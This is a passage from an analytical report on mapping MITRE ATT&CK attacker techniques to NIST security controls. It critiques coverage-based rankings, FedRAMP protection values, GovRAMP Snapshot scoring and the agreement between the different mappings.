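- CA-8 Penetration Testing and RA-5 Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning
- CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change and CM-8 System Component Inventory
- IA-2 Identification and Authentication
- SI-2 Flaw Remediation, which includes patching, and SI-10 Information Input Validation

These are the 20 controls with the highest technique counts, so sorting the controls by that count would have given the same set as the six measures and the clustering. The clustering contributed the cut-off at 20.

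The headline result is that the 20 controls mitigate 134 techniques and, on average, 72% of the techniques an attacker uses. It sounds less impressive beside the figures for other sets of controls:

| Controls in place | Techniques covered, of 188 | Average share of an attacker's techniques |
|---|---|---|
| SI-4 alone | 120 (64%) | 71% |
| The 20 critical controls | 134 (71%) | 72% |
| The other 81 controls | 111 (59%) | 54% |
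| All 101 controls | 135 (72%) | 73% |

An organisation that adopts only SI-4 scores within two percentage points of the maximum in the last column. Nineteen more controls, including access control, patching and authentication, add one percentage point. The remaining 278 controls in SP 800-53 add only one more technique to those covered. Coverage can't distinguish a good security programme from a weak one if a single control earns nearly the full score.

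A smaller set of controls could cover more techniques than these 20. SI-4 leaves 15 of the 135 reachable techniques uncovered, so even if each needed a different control, 16 controls would cover all 135. That is one more technique with four fewer controls. The study's ranking doesn't show this because it scores each control separately, giving SI-4 and CM-6 full credit for the techniques they share. An organisation would still be unwise to adopt the smaller set. Coverage is the wrong target when selecting controls to improve security, because the resulting set might leave out patching or authentication if other controls already count against the same techniques.

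### The case for a first ranking

Rahman and Williams acknowledge most of these weaknesses. The mapping doesn't show whether a control mitigates a technique fully or partially, or whether it is enough by itself. They didn't investigate why SI-4 ranks first. They also left out cost, implementation time and staff, and they note that ATT&CK's records may not reflect how often attackers use each technique.

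SI-4 probably ranks first because NIST worded it so broadly. How much it helps depends on where an organisation applies it, which the count of 120 techniques doesn't reflect. In the paper's example, a company monitors its desktop computers but not its mobile devices, so an attacker could still run commands on the phones.

The paper defends the ranking on the grounds that organisations with nothing in place need somewhere to start. It cites a survey by the security vendor BullGuard in which 43% of small and medium-sized businesses in the US and UK had no security software on their computers. The 20 controls are reasonable advice for such a business, and the paper reports that they overlap with 13 of the 20 critical controls on an older CIS list, taken from a 2018 article. This overlap supports the ranking only modestly, because lists of basic precautions tend to be similar however they are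 made.

The order within the list is harder to defend. The paper says that organisations "must" give top priority to four controls: SI-4, SI-3, CM-2 and CM-6. SI-4 covers monitoring, and a small business may have nobody to read the alerts it produces. SI-2, which covers patching, ties for last place among the 20 because it mitigates only 34 techniques. One of them is Exploit Public-Facing Application, a frequent first step in an attack, and exploiting software vulnerabilities is now the most common way for attackers to get in.

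The method is more useful when an organisation supplies its own data. Rahman and Williams suggest replacing the 669 attackers with those known to target the organisation's industry, such as energy or finance, and they published their code so that others could rerun the analysis. They also propose using their scores in methods that account for cost. Such methods would still need a measure of how much each control does. Protection values, which are weights for NIST controls, are meant to provide it.

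### Ranking by three supply-chain attacks

Williams and a larger group later tried a narrower approach. Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Chain*, started from three well-known attacks on the software supply chain, in which attackers reach their victims through software the victims rely on:

- SolarWinds, where attackers slipped malware into a company's software while it was being built
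- Log4j, where attackers exploited an accidental flaw in a widely used logging library
- XZ Utils, where an attacker spent more than two years gaining the trust of a volunteer developer and then planted a backdoor

The researchers read 106 reports on these attacks and identified 114 ATT&CK techniques. They then matched the techniques to 73 tasks, a list that combines the recommendations of ten supply-chain security frameworks. A task resembles a NIST control, and its score is:

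score = number of the three attacks it helps against × number of techniques it mitigates

Multi-factor authentication, for example, helps against two attacks and mitigates two techniques, so it scores 4. Role-based access control scores 90, system monitoring 87 and boundary protection 75.

Broad safeguards therefore rank highest again, even with a different catalog and a newer version of ATT&CK (16.1). Of the 37 scored tasks, 27 help against all three attacks, so the number of attacks a task helps against makes little difference to the order. Hamer and colleagues were surprised that most of their top ten tasks are general security measures. They suggest that supply-chain risks resemble other security risks, or that organisations need to deal with the basics first. Both may be true, but general measures would score highly anyway because the score is based on counting techniques. They also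 note that the approach misses tasks that support the whole effort, such as governance.

The score counts every technique equally, but blocking one essential step can matter more than hindering dozens of others. For example, SLSA, a framework for protecting the process that turns source code into finished software, contains only 8% of the tasks that Hamer and colleagues matched to the SolarWinds attack. Yet the attackers got their malware to thousands of customers by tampering with that process, and most of the other techniques came later, inside the customers' networks.

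The researchers found three defences that the reports recommended but that matched none of the 73 tasks: supporting open-source projects with money or staff, using automated scanning tools throughout the development environment, and arranging partnerships for responding to attacks. The 2022 ranking could not have revealed these gaps because it counted only existing pairs, which exclude any defence missing from the catalog.

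The mapping behind the scores is stricter than MITRE's. In *Your ATs to Ts*, Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of techniques and tasks in four ways: by following chains of existing mappings, by asking a language model, through ATT&CK's mitigations, and from the incident reports. They found 4,458 candidate pairs and kept the 251 that appeared in the results of at least three methods. This filter removes many doubtful pairs but also some good ones. For example, the mapping lists only one task for Brute Force, role-based access control, and omits multi-factor authentication, which ATT&CK recommends as a mitigation for that technique.

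In August 2026 the researchers extended the mapping by hand to 42 more techniques and paired system monitoring with 27 of them. Seven of the ten most used unmapped techniques in the 2022 study were Discovery techniques. All seven now have a task, and for six of them it is system monitoring. Closing this gap required only a decision to count monitoring, an existing safeguard, as a defence against Discovery.

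### Errors in the list of techniques

Any ranking based on particular attacks also depends on finding the right techniques in the reports. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 automated methods of finding them on 90 reports about the same three attacks. According to the paper, the best method found about 90% of the techniques, but these called for only 77% of the tasks that the full list would have.

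Errors in the technique list clearly carry over, but they may grow less than these figures suggest. Elsewhere the paper reports that the highest share of techniques found was 75% for SolarWinds, 85% for XZ Utils and 87% for Log4j. It also reports that all 29 methods missed system monitoring, which is hard to explain because the published mapping pairs that task with dozens of techniques.

Automated tools can pass on errors in the mapping too. *SMSI* (2026) describes a system that starts from known vulnerabilities in a product, predicts the techniques they enable and looks up NIST controls in the MITRE mapping. It treats the lookup as having a precision of 1.0, so every technique-control pair is correct by definition. The system scores each control by giving a weight of 72% to the presence of a pair and 28% to text similarity, then multiplies the result by the severity of the vulnerability.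 A mistaken pair, such as account lockout against offline password cracking, would therefore get a high score whenever the vulnerability is severe.

### Choosing controls under a budget

Researchers have long treated the choice of controls as an optimisation problem. In its simplest form, the knapsack problem, each control *i* has a value *vᵢ* and a cost *cᵢ*, and the organisation has a budget *B*:

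choose the set of controls with the largest total value Σ*vᵢ*, such that the total cost Σ*cᵢ* ≤ *B*

This adds the cost that Rahman and Williams left out, but adding up values ignores how controls interact. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) gives a small example in which an attacker can reach a database directly, through a router or through a workstation. The defender can afford two of four controls, which reduce the attacker's chance of success by 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 where they apply. The best pair is the 0.4 control and one of the 0.1 controls, rather than the two strongest that a ranking by effectiveness would pick, because the result depends on which routes each control protects.

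*Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (Huff, Dale and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both cost and the order of an attacker's steps, but uses ATT&CK's mitigations instead of NIST controls. A language model extracted the techniques of some 180 attackers from about 1,900 threat reports and rated each mitigation from 1 to 5 for cost, difficulty and effectiveness. Human analysts checked the ratings. Costs also depend on how mature an organisation's security is. A cheap and fairly simple mitigation uses 40% of the budget at the lowest level of maturity, but 16% at the highest.

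The researchers then simulated attackers who follow sequences of techniques seen in real incidents, and trained a program to choose mitigations against ten attackers at a time. The defender loses if any of the ten achieves its goal. The program won 37.5% of the simulations, compared with 33.9% for a conventional optimisation method. In another set of simulations, the figures were 2.6% and 1.8%. Because the results change this much between test sets, they are of little use for estimating how often a real organisation would be safe.

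The recommendations are short enough to act on. For one US school district, the system recommended network segmentation, blocking suspicious behaviour on computers, user training and restricting changes to the Windows registry. A similar district with different strengths got the same four plus account use policies. Huff and colleagues don't report whether either district had fewer incidents afterwards.

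The study's final selection step is a knapsack problem, so two mitigations against the same technique both count in full. In a coverage problem, the second would add nothing. The real benefit of a second mitigation is usually somewhere in between, and finding it requires knowing how often the first one fails.

Léveillé and Jaskolka (2025), in *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues*, object that most optimisation methods need probabilities that nobody knows accurately in practice, such as how likely a threat is or how often a control works. Many methods also leave out dependencies between controls, and some try every possible combination, which soon becomes impossible because there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 controls from 101.

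Their own method treats choosing controls as a game between a defender and an attacker who has particular targets. The analyst can specify that one control requires another, so that a selection with audit review but no audit records is invalid. They tested the method on a fictional Canadian military system, using Canada's catalog of controls. It doesn't require estimates of how likely each attack is, but an analyst still has to rate from 0 to 1 how well each control protects each asset. The MITRE mapping can at most suggest which ratings should be above zero.

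## FedRAMP and GovRAMP baselines weighted by ATT&amp;CK

In 2021 FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, scored NIST controls against ATT&CK. These scores, which it calls protection values, provide the number for benefit that methods need to weigh a control's benefit against its cost. They had little visible effect on FedRAMP's own baselines, but GovRAMP, a similar programme for states and localities, uses them to decide which controls cloud providers should put in place first.

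### The two programmes

FedRAMP began in December 2011, according to Young's White House memo *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024). It lets agencies reuse the results of one assessment of a cloud service instead of each doing their own. Its baselines add some controls to NIST's Low, Moderate and High baselines.

GovRAMP began in April 2020 as StateRAMP. The organisation is a non-profit that serves state and local governments, schools, universities and operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *Security Assessment Framework* (2026). It bases its Low, Moderate and High levels on FedRAMP's. AWS reports that Texas, Arizona and Utah recognise GovRAMP statuses in their procurement rules, so a provider's GovRAMP status can affect which contracts it can win.

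### How FedRAMP scored the controls

FedRAMP worked with a team from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, whose .govCAR method compares an agency's defences with known threats. They first scored the controls in SP 800-53 Revision 4 against a list of attacker actions from the National Security Agency. They then switched to Revision 5 and ATT&CK 8.2 and analysed every control in FedRAMP's High baseline, according to *FedRAMP Seeks Comments on Threat-Based Scoring Approach to Authorizations* (Edwards, 2022).

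The scorers graded how well each control protects against, detects and responds to each technique it was paired with. *What Is the Threat-Based Risk Profiling Methodology in FedRAMP?*, a summary by the compliance software company Continuum GRC, lists the possible grades as limited, moderate, significant and not applicable. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense grades cloud products on the same three functions.

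The first round of scoring had taken almost a year, so FedRAMP looked for shortcuts. Continuum GRC describes four ways in which a control could get its score:

- Most controls got theirs from the work of MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE foundation that ran the Center for Threat-Informed Defense at the time.
- An enhancement got the same score as its base control, unless the scorers could justify a different one.
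- Some controls that MITRE Engenuity had not assessed inherited the score of a similar control.
- The scorers assessed the remaining controls individually, by the types of attack they address.

If MITRE Engenuity's work means the MITRE mapping, as seems likely, the scorers had to supply the grades themselves, because the mapping has none.

FedRAMP published the results with a guide, *Threat-Based Controls Scoring*. The data set contains the protection values, the grades for every technique, the assumptions behind each control's score, and a heat map of how often attackers use each technique. Readers can therefore look up the reasoning behind a score, which they can't do with the MITRE mapping. The guide doesn't explain how the grades combine into a protection value, or whether common techniques count for more.

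The table shows the highest values, as reported in Devo's blog series *Threat-Based Methodology*. The value for the eighth-ranked control is calculated from the gap Devo gives between seventh and eighth place.

| Rank | Control | Protection value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CM-6 Configuration Settings | 208.86 |
| 2–7 (tied) | AU-6 Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | 206.65 |
| 2–7 (tied) | AU-6(1) Automated Process Integration | 206.65 |
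| 2–7 (tied) | AU-6(3) Correlate Audit Record Repositories | 206.65 |
| 2–7 (tied) | AU-6(4) Central Review and Analysis | 206.65 |
| 2–7 (tied) | AU-6(5) Integrated Analysis of Audit Records | 206.65 |
| 2–7 (tied) | AU-6(6) Correlation with Physical Monitoring | 206.65 |
| 8 | | 178.09 |
| Last | | 0 |

Devo, which sells log analysis software, presents the top seven controls as a reason to buy its product. But six of the seven are AU-6 and its enhancements, all with the same value. One of these, AU-6(6), compares audit records with physical access records, such as those from badge readers. This could expose someone using a colleague's computer while the colleague is out of the building, but it adds little against a remote attacker, so its value is almost certainly a copy of AU-6's.

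Because AU-6's five enhancements copy its score, an organisation that adopts the top seven in order gets only two distinct measures, secure settings (CM-6) and log review (AU-6). Adding up the protection values also counts the benefit of log review six times, for a total of 1,239.9, almost six times the value of CM-6. The scores do cover enhancements and the audit family, both of which the MITRE mapping leaves out, but a copied score doesn't measure what an enhancement adds to its base control.

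### What the scores changed in FedRAMP's baselines

In Federal News Network's *A threat-based methodology is FedRAMP’s next step toward simplicity with rigor*, Brian Conrad, then FedRAMP's acting director, said the scoring was meant to put some rigour behind each added control, so that FedRAMP was not adding controls "just because we think it's a good idea".

The draft baselines came out in December 2021. Cooper (2021), in *FedRAMP Seeks Feedback on Draft Rev. 5 Baselines*, reports how many additional controls FedRAMP included after applying the scores. The table lists these alongside the totals before and after the update. The final totals come from FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023), and the earlier totals are derived from the changes listed in Wilson Consulting Group's *FedRAMP Has New Baseline Security Control Requirements* (2024).

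| Baseline | Total under Revision 4 | Additions in the 2021 draft | Final total, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 125 | 1 | 156 |
| Moderate | 325 | 17 | 323 |
| High | 421 | 22 | 410 |

A-LIGN and Schellman, which both assess cloud providers for FedRAMP, credit the scores with limiting the number of additions. Schellman writes that the threat-based method kept additions "to a minimum", and A-LIGN's *Understanding the New FedRAMP Rev 5 Baselines* calls the method the most noteworthy difference from the previous baselines.

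NIST's baselines affected the final totals more than the scores did. The Low baseline grew by 31 controls because NIST's own Low baseline now has 149, to which FedRAMP added seven. FedRAMP kept every control in NIST's baselines, regardless of their protection values, and the only others it included came from its own earlier baselines. The scores could therefore influence only which of its earlier additions FedRAMP kept.

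Even the fall in the High and Moderate totals is weak evidence that the scores made a difference, because NIST had moved some of FedRAMP's earlier additions into its own baselines, especially at High. Those controls still apply to providers but no longer count as FedRAMP's additions. At Low, additions rose from one in the draft to seven in the final version. FedRAMP's presentation of the final baselines doesn't mention the scores, and its release notice, *Rev. 5 Baselines Have Been Approved and Released!* (2023), emphasises alignment with NIST. The guide to the data says only that the results helped "inform" the update.

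The data set also includes a cut line that marks off the lowest-scoring fifth of controls. In a baseline of about 400 controls, that is about 80, whereas the High baseline shrank by 11. FedRAMP was probably right not to cut everything below the line, since groundwork such as an asset inventory can also score low.

FedScoop's *FedRAMP eyes .govCAR for other authorization applications*, from October 2021, lists eight further uses of the scores that FedRAMP was considering. They included concentrating annual assessments on the most effective controls and letting a service go live once it had a subset of controls in place.

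According to Continuum GRC, the full method had two more phases. Assessors would split each control into smaller items and mark each one as satisfied or not. A calculation would then combine these results with the protection values to produce a risk profile of the service. Unlike the protection values alone, the profile would have reflected how well each provider had implemented its controls.

### GovRAMP's Snapshot and Core status

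GovRAMP uses protection values to choose a small first set of controls, much as FedRAMP had considered doing. Its Security Snapshot assesses 40 controls for providers at an early stage. Core, which GovRAMP added to its framework in February 2025, requires 60. AWS outlines the path to full authorisation as follows.

| Status | Controls | Assessor | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 40 | GovRAMP's own office | 3 weeks |
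| Core | 60 | GovRAMP's own office | 1 to 3 months |
| Ready | Minimum mandatory requirements | Accredited outside company | 3 to 6 months |
| Authorized | Full baseline | Accredited outside company | 12 to 18 months |

Since January 2024, a provider's Snapshot result has been a percentage weighted by protection value, according to GovRAMP's *Single Security Snapshot*. In effect:

Snapshot score = 100 × (total protection value of the controls in place) ÷ (total protection value of all 40 controls)

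CM-6 has a value of 208.86 in FedRAMP's data. If the other 39 controls averaged 100, CM-6 would be worth about 5 points out of 100, and the others about 2.4 points each on average. A provider with every control except CM-6 would score about 95, although poor settings could undermine several of its other controls.

Providers in the Progressing Snapshot programme submit new evidence every quarter. According to AWS, a score that stays the same or falls can trigger an escalation process, and since January 2026 a product has needed a score above zero to appear on GovRAMP's public list of products in progress. This rewards providers for starting with heavily weighted controls, as AWS advises its customers to do, beginning with access control, authentication and configuration management. An error in the weights would therefore affect what providers work on, which was hardly possible in FedRAMP's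 baselines.

GovRAMP describes the 40 controls as the "most impactful" according to their protection values, but it chose them only from the minimum requirements for Ready status, so the Snapshot excludes any other control, however high its protection value. The weights may not depend on ATT&CK alone. GovRAMP's *Progressing Security Snapshot Program* also lists a control's effect on a provider's readiness to advance through GovRAMP's process as a factor in the scores.

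The Snapshot's 40 controls come from nine NIST families. AWS gives SI-3 Malicious Code Protection and CM-6 as examples of higher-weighted controls, and both rank near the top in Rahman and Williams' study. Some, such as IR-4 Incident Handling and MA-3 Maintenance Tools, come from families that the MITRE mapping excludes. None come from the families for staff training, personnel security or physical security, so a provider could score 100% without screening its employees. GovRAMP's *Document Library* includes a Snapshot Controls Matrix that sets out the criteria and explains the scoring.

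GovRAMP Core has some of the same strengths and weaknesses. GovRAMP used ATT&CK to select Core's 60 controls and aligned them with the Moderate level, according to its *Core Verification*. The list in Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) GovRAMP CORE* (2026) includes control enhancements such as AC-2(7), which is not in any NIST baseline.

Core's omissions are harder to explain. It leaves out AC-7, the account lockout control, and AU-6, despite AU-6's protection value of 206.65. Core does include AU-7, which requires tools for searching audit records and producing reports from them, and AU-11, which requires providers to keep those records. A provider can therefore achieve Core status with searchable logs that nobody regularly reviews, although SI-4 System Monitoring, in the Snapshot, may fill part of this gap. AU-6 may be missing because it isn't among the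 minimum requirements for Ready.

A perfect Snapshot score covers only a small part of what full authorisation requires. FedRAMP's Moderate baseline, on which GovRAMP bases its own, has 323 controls. The Snapshot has about an eighth as many, and Core about a fifth. GovRAMP recommends that providers who reach 100% pursue a higher status.

### FedRAMP drops its parameter values

CM-6 has the highest protection value of any control, but each organisation chooses its own settings under it, so two providers can get the same credit for very different defences.

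FedRAMP used to narrow such differences by setting most parameters itself. In June 2026 it decided to remove the vast majority of those values, along with nearly all the requirements it had added to individual controls. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision.

First, the values suited government systems better than commercial cloud services. Most came from older standards that the US defence and homeland security departments had agreed on before they used commercial clouds. The values pushed providers to build separate government versions of their products, but FedRAMP wants agencies to use the commercial ones.

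FedRAMP's other reason is that providers had come to treat its minimum values as targets, and almost none tried to exceed them in their security plans. If FedRAMP required an action at least every 30 days, providers committed to every 30 days, even where their commercial service might perform it daily.

Providers must now set their own values, based on what their service does, and record them for FedRAMP and the agencies to review. FedRAMP expects this to improve both the controls and the documentation. There is a strong case that the documentation will improve, since a provider that acts daily can now write "daily". It is less clear that security will improve, because the provider in FedRAMP's own example may already have been acting daily, in which case the 30-day value did not harm its security. A provider that acts every 60 days also no longer breaks a fixed rule, so a reviewer has to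 notice the interval and object to it.

The change applies to existing services from their first independent assessment completed after 1 January 2027. It may not last long in this form, because FedRAMP is replacing the current process with FedRAMP 20x and will stop accepting new applications under the old one on 11 June 2027. But FedRAMP's published controls already reflect the decision. In its *Configuration Management (CM)*, the CM-1 entry has NIST's blanks where the organisation must name who receives the policy.

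Providers who now have to set these parameters will get little help from ATT&CK mappings. The MITRE mapping, the protection values and the CIS model all assess a control as a whole, so none of them contains parameter values. For example, AWS reports that GovRAMP requires providers to install software updates within 30 days of release. The MITRE mapping pairs SI-2 Flaw Remediation with Exploit Public-Facing Application, but the pair is the same whether a provider installs updates after two days or 30. To choose between those limits, a provider needs to know how soon attackers start exploiting newly published flaws, which ATT&CK doesn't track.

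## How far the mappings agree and whether they have been tested

Two mappings can disagree about a control without either being wrong. One may exclude detection by design, or cover whole controls where the other covers control enhancements. Comparing them therefore starts with checking what each is meant to record.

MITRE has published a second mapping between ATT&CK and SP 800-53, which differs from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's in almost every respect. In *Cyber Resiliency Approaches and Controls to Mitigate Adversary Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures*, Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues (2021) cover controls for cyber resiliency, the ability of a system to withstand and recover from attacks as well as prevent them. They wrote the mapping for a US Air Force Research Laboratory tool that helps engineers choose controls, and name the effect each control could have on the attacker.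 The table compares it with the others.

| Mapping | Paired with ATT&CK | Stated relation | Grades | Detection | ATT&CK version | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE mapping | Whole NIST controls | Mitigates | None | Out by rule, but SI-4 and CA-7 are in | 16.1 | Seven versions since 2020 |
| Cyber resiliency mapping | NIST controls and enhancements | Named effects, such as Delay | None | In, as a separate effect | 9 | Second revision, December 2021 |
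| CIS Community Defense Model 2.0 | CIS Safeguards | Defends against | None | In, counted with prevention | 8.2 | Version 3.0 followed after five years |
| Cloud and product mappings | Product features | Protects, detects or responds | Minimal to significant | In, graded separately | 16.1 for three of five platforms | One platform at a time |
| Cloud Controls Matrix mapping | Whole cloud controls | Mitigates, with a written reason | None | No separate label | 17.1 | New in January 2026 |
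| FedRAMP protection values | NIST controls and enhancements | Protects, detects or responds | Limited to significant, combined into one number | In, graded separately | 8.2 | Scored in 2021, still in use at GovRAMP |
| Supply-chain mapping by Hamer and colleagues | Tasks from ten frameworks | Mitigates | None | In, as system monitoring | 16.1 | Extended in August 2026 |

The clearest conflict is over audit, incident response and maintenance. FedRAMP's protection values rank AU-6 (audit record review) joint second among all controls. GovRAMP's Snapshot counts IR-4 (Incident Handling) and MA-3 (Maintenance Tools) towards a provider's score, and its Core status requires two more audit controls. The MITRE mapping has no pairs for any of these controls because it excludes their families. A cloud provider that ranked controls by their pairs in the MITRE mapping would put all of them last, and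 GovRAMP would then lower its score for leaving them out.

This conflict comes from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's scope rules, not from evidence about the controls. Readers can easily misjudge where the rule on detection applies. Bodeau and colleagues write that the Center's mapping doesn't identify controls for detection, although it pairs SI-4 System Monitoring with more techniques than almost any other control.

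Agreement between mappings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share sources and people. The Center for Internet Security helped build the MITRE mapping, and both it and MITRE's mappers linked controls to techniques through ATT&CK's own mitigations. FedRAMP took most of its scores from MITRE Engenuity's work. Bodeau and colleagues used the MITRE mapping to inform their analysis of ordinary security measures. An error in ATT&CK's list of mitigations could therefore turn up in all four. (A further MITRE product, which MITRE's *Mappings* page lists, links NIST controls to D3FEND, a catalog of defensive techniques.)

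### Effects that a test could refute

Bodeau and colleagues describe their pairs as "testable hypotheses". They use a fixed vocabulary with five broad effects on an attack: redirect, preclude, impede, limit and expose. Each covers several narrower effects. Impede, for instance, covers Contain, Degrade, Delay and Exert (making the attacker work harder). In their analysis, "mitigating" a technique in the MITRE mapping can mean precluding it, impeding it or limiting its damage.

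Testers could measure the narrower effects. For Delay, they could time the technique with and without the control. For Contain, they could check whether malware reaches only a specified set of resources, and for Shorten, whether the system recovers within a specified time.

A mapping that says only that AC-7, the account lockout control, mitigates Brute Force doesn't specify an effect to measure, whereas a tester can measure how long AC-7 delays password guessing. If a system locks an account for 15 minutes after five wrong guesses, an attacker gets at most 480 guesses a day and needs about three weeks to try a list of 10,000 common passwords. If the system allows 500 wrong guesses before each lockout, the same list takes about five hours. AC-7 is in place in both cases, and only measuring the delay shows the difference.

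Bodeau and colleagues state that the effects in their mapping are predictions. They based the mapping on engineering analysis, whereas ATT&CK's own content comes from observed attacks. They also warn that including a control in a system's requirements doesn't guarantee any effect, because the effect depends on the parameters chosen, how engineers implement the control and how people use it. The Air Force tool was due to get small scripts for each technique that testers could run to measure the effects, but the mapping contains no results from such tests.

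A better vocabulary does not prevent repetition either. For eight of the twelve techniques under the Execution tactic, the mapping lists the same measure, active deception, which lures attackers into a decoy environment, with the same effects and nearly the same controls each time. An analyst may have good reasons for that, but the pattern resembles the MITRE mapping, which gives many techniques the same seven broad controls.

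The mapping also covers only direct effects. It leaves out sub-techniques because Bodeau and colleagues found that they differ little in which resiliency controls apply. That finding is doubtful for Brute Force, where an account lockout works against Password Guessing but not against Password Cracking.

### One technique in four mappings

T1078 Valid Accounts is a good test case because many kinds of control apply to it. According to MITRE's *Valid Accounts*, attackers use the credentials of existing accounts to gain access to a system, keep that access, gain privileges or avoid detection. They may not need malware, and if the account's owner has left the organization, that person won't be there to notice the misuse.

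The table groups the controls that four mappings list for the technique. The grouping is approximate because a control such as AC-2 serves several purposes. The first column and the Microsoft 365 entries come from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1078 Valid Accounts Mappings*. The Cloud Controls Matrix entries come from the Center's *T1078 Valid Accounts*.

| Type of defence | MITRE mapping (ATT&CK 14.1) | Cyber resiliency mapping (ATT&CK 9) | Cloud Controls Matrix (ATT&CK 17.1) | Microsoft 365 (ATT&CK 14.1) |
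|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password rules | IA-5 | IA-5 | IAM-15 | Password Policy, Password Protection |
| Second factor at login | IA-2, which doesn't require one | | IAM-14 | Conditional Access |
| Removing or cutting off accounts | AC-2 | | IAM-07 | Audit Solutions, Conditional Access Evaluation |
| Limiting privileges | AC-3, AC-5, AC-6 | AC-6(7) | | Role Based Access Control and two others |
| Safer software development | SA-3, SA-4, SA-8, SA-10, SA-11, SA-15, SA-17 | AT-3, IA-5(7), SA-8 | DSP-07, I&S-05 | |
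| Monitoring and response | CA-7, SI-4 | AU-6(3), SI-4(16) | | Security Alerts and five others |
| False information for attackers | | SC-30(4), SI-20 | | |
| Configuration and network limits | CA-3, CM-5, CM-6, CM-7, SC-7, SC-43 | | | Secure Score |
| Other | IA-12, RA-5, SC-28, SR-6 | | | Lateral Movements |
| Total | 25 | 9 | 5 | 16 |

The two mappings of SP 800-53, made by two MITRE teams, share few controls. With enhancements replaced by their base controls, the cyber resiliency mapping lists eight controls, four of which are also in the MITRE mapping: AC-6, IA-5, SA-8 and SI-4. The two lists together name 29 controls, so they agree on 14% of them. Differences in scope explain part of the gap. The MITRE mapping excludes the control families that contain AT-3 (training for specific roles) and AU-6, while the cyber resiliency mapping leaves out indirect effects, which probably removes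 several development controls.

Password rules are the only type of defence in all four mappings. They make a password harder to guess but do little once an attacker has stolen it. A second factor helps then, but only two of the four mappings clearly include one. The MITRE mapping lists IA-2, which an organisation can meet with passwords alone. The cyber resiliency mapping has no second factor for this technique because it is based on three ATT&CK mitigations, which cover developer guidance, password policies and privileged accounts. An organisation that chose only the controls on which most mappings agree would therefore miss the second factor, one of the best defences.

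The Center's mappings are inconsistent about audit logs. The Center excludes the audit family from its NIST mapping, but its Microsoft 365 entries list Microsoft's audit log as protection against Valid Accounts, on the grounds that administrators can use it to find and remove unneeded accounts. They also list Microsoft's incident response features as a response to the technique. By the same reasoning, the NIST mapping would pair both AU-6 and IR-4 with Valid Accounts.

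The Microsoft entries give more information about how strong each control is. They grade role-based access control as minimal because it limits what attackers can do with an account but doesn't stop the different ways of misusing one. They also grade Privileged Identity Management, which can remove administrator roles that people no longer need, as minimal because it helps with only one of the sub-techniques. The MITRE mapping does not distinguish the comparable NIST controls, AC-3 and AC-6, from other controls by strength.

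Written reasons do not guarantee a good pair. The reason given for mapping to I&S-05, which separates production systems from test systems, includes advice against storing passwords in code. The advice is sensible, but an organisation can fully separate its environments and still have passwords in its code. The reason given for DSP-07, data protection by design, repeats ATT&CK's definition of the technique before giving similar advice.

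Only the cyber resiliency mapping distinguishes the stages of an attack. According to this mapping, a review of users' privileges, AC-6(7), should preempt the technique when attackers are trying to get in, and should make their work harder and reduce the damage once they are inside and want to stay or gain privileges.

The controls a reader finds also depend on whether they look up a technique or one of its sub-techniques. In the Cloud Controls Matrix mapping, Valid Accounts has five controls, but its sub-technique Cloud Accounts has 11. A cloud customer who checked only the parent technique would miss at least six. The MITRE mapping repeats one list of controls for the sub-techniques of Brute Force, but its lists for the sub-techniques of Valid Accounts differ. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1078 Valid Accounts* lists 22 controls for Cloud Accounts and 12 for Domain Accounts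 in the data for ATT&CK 10.1.

The MITRE mapping has also changed its answer over time. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense listed 24 controls for the technique in its ATT&CK 8.2 data, 23 for version 10.1 and 25 for version 14.1. These totals hide more movement than they show:

- Between 8.2 and 10.1, PL-8 and SA-12 dropped out and SR-6 came in. PL-8 belongs to an excluded family, and NIST had withdrawn SA-12 and moved its subject to the new SR family.
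- Between 10.1 and 14.1, penetration testing (CA-8) and developer training (SA-16) dropped out. Information exchange (CA-3), least functionality (CM-7), boundary protection (SC-7) and usage restrictions (SC-43) came in.

In total, 29 controls appear in at least one version and 20 appear in all three. The first set of changes mostly corrected mistakes. The second set is harder to judge because the mapping doesn't include reasons. Penetration testing (CA-8) can expose weak accounts as well in 2023 as in 2021, so an organisation that had adopted it for this purpose can't tell whether the mappers changed their minds or the advice in ATT&CK changed.

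### How often people agree

Hamer and colleagues, who mapped ATT&CK techniques to 73 supply-chain security tasks, measured agreement in two ways and got very different results.

The first measurement compared four methods of pairing ATT&CK techniques with tasks: chains of existing mappings, a language model, ATT&CK's mitigations and incident reports. One chain led from the technique Unsecured Credentials to NIST's SA-15, then to a NIST framework for secure software, and finally to the task of using automated scanning tools. Together the methods proposed about 30% of all possible pairs, but at least three methods agreed on only 6% of the proposed pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

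The low figure somewhat overstates the disagreement. Incident reports about three attacks mention only some techniques, so the people who read them might have accepted some of the pairs missing from that method. But much of the disagreement is real. For example, the language model accepted that producing attestations (formal statements about how software was made) mitigates Masquerading, in which attackers disguise malicious files as legitimate ones, but the final mapping doesn't include that pair.

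The second measurement compared two people. To extend the mapping, two researchers independently judged 437 candidate pairs, using the descriptions of the techniques and tasks. They disagreed on 26, so they agreed on 94%. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The result was 0.85, which Hamer and colleagues call almost perfect. Trained people with the same definitions can evidently reach the same answers. But these two belonged to the same research group and judged a list that earlier steps had already filtered. The figure doesn't show how well MITRE's mappers would agree with FedRAMP's scorers, who worked with different rules.

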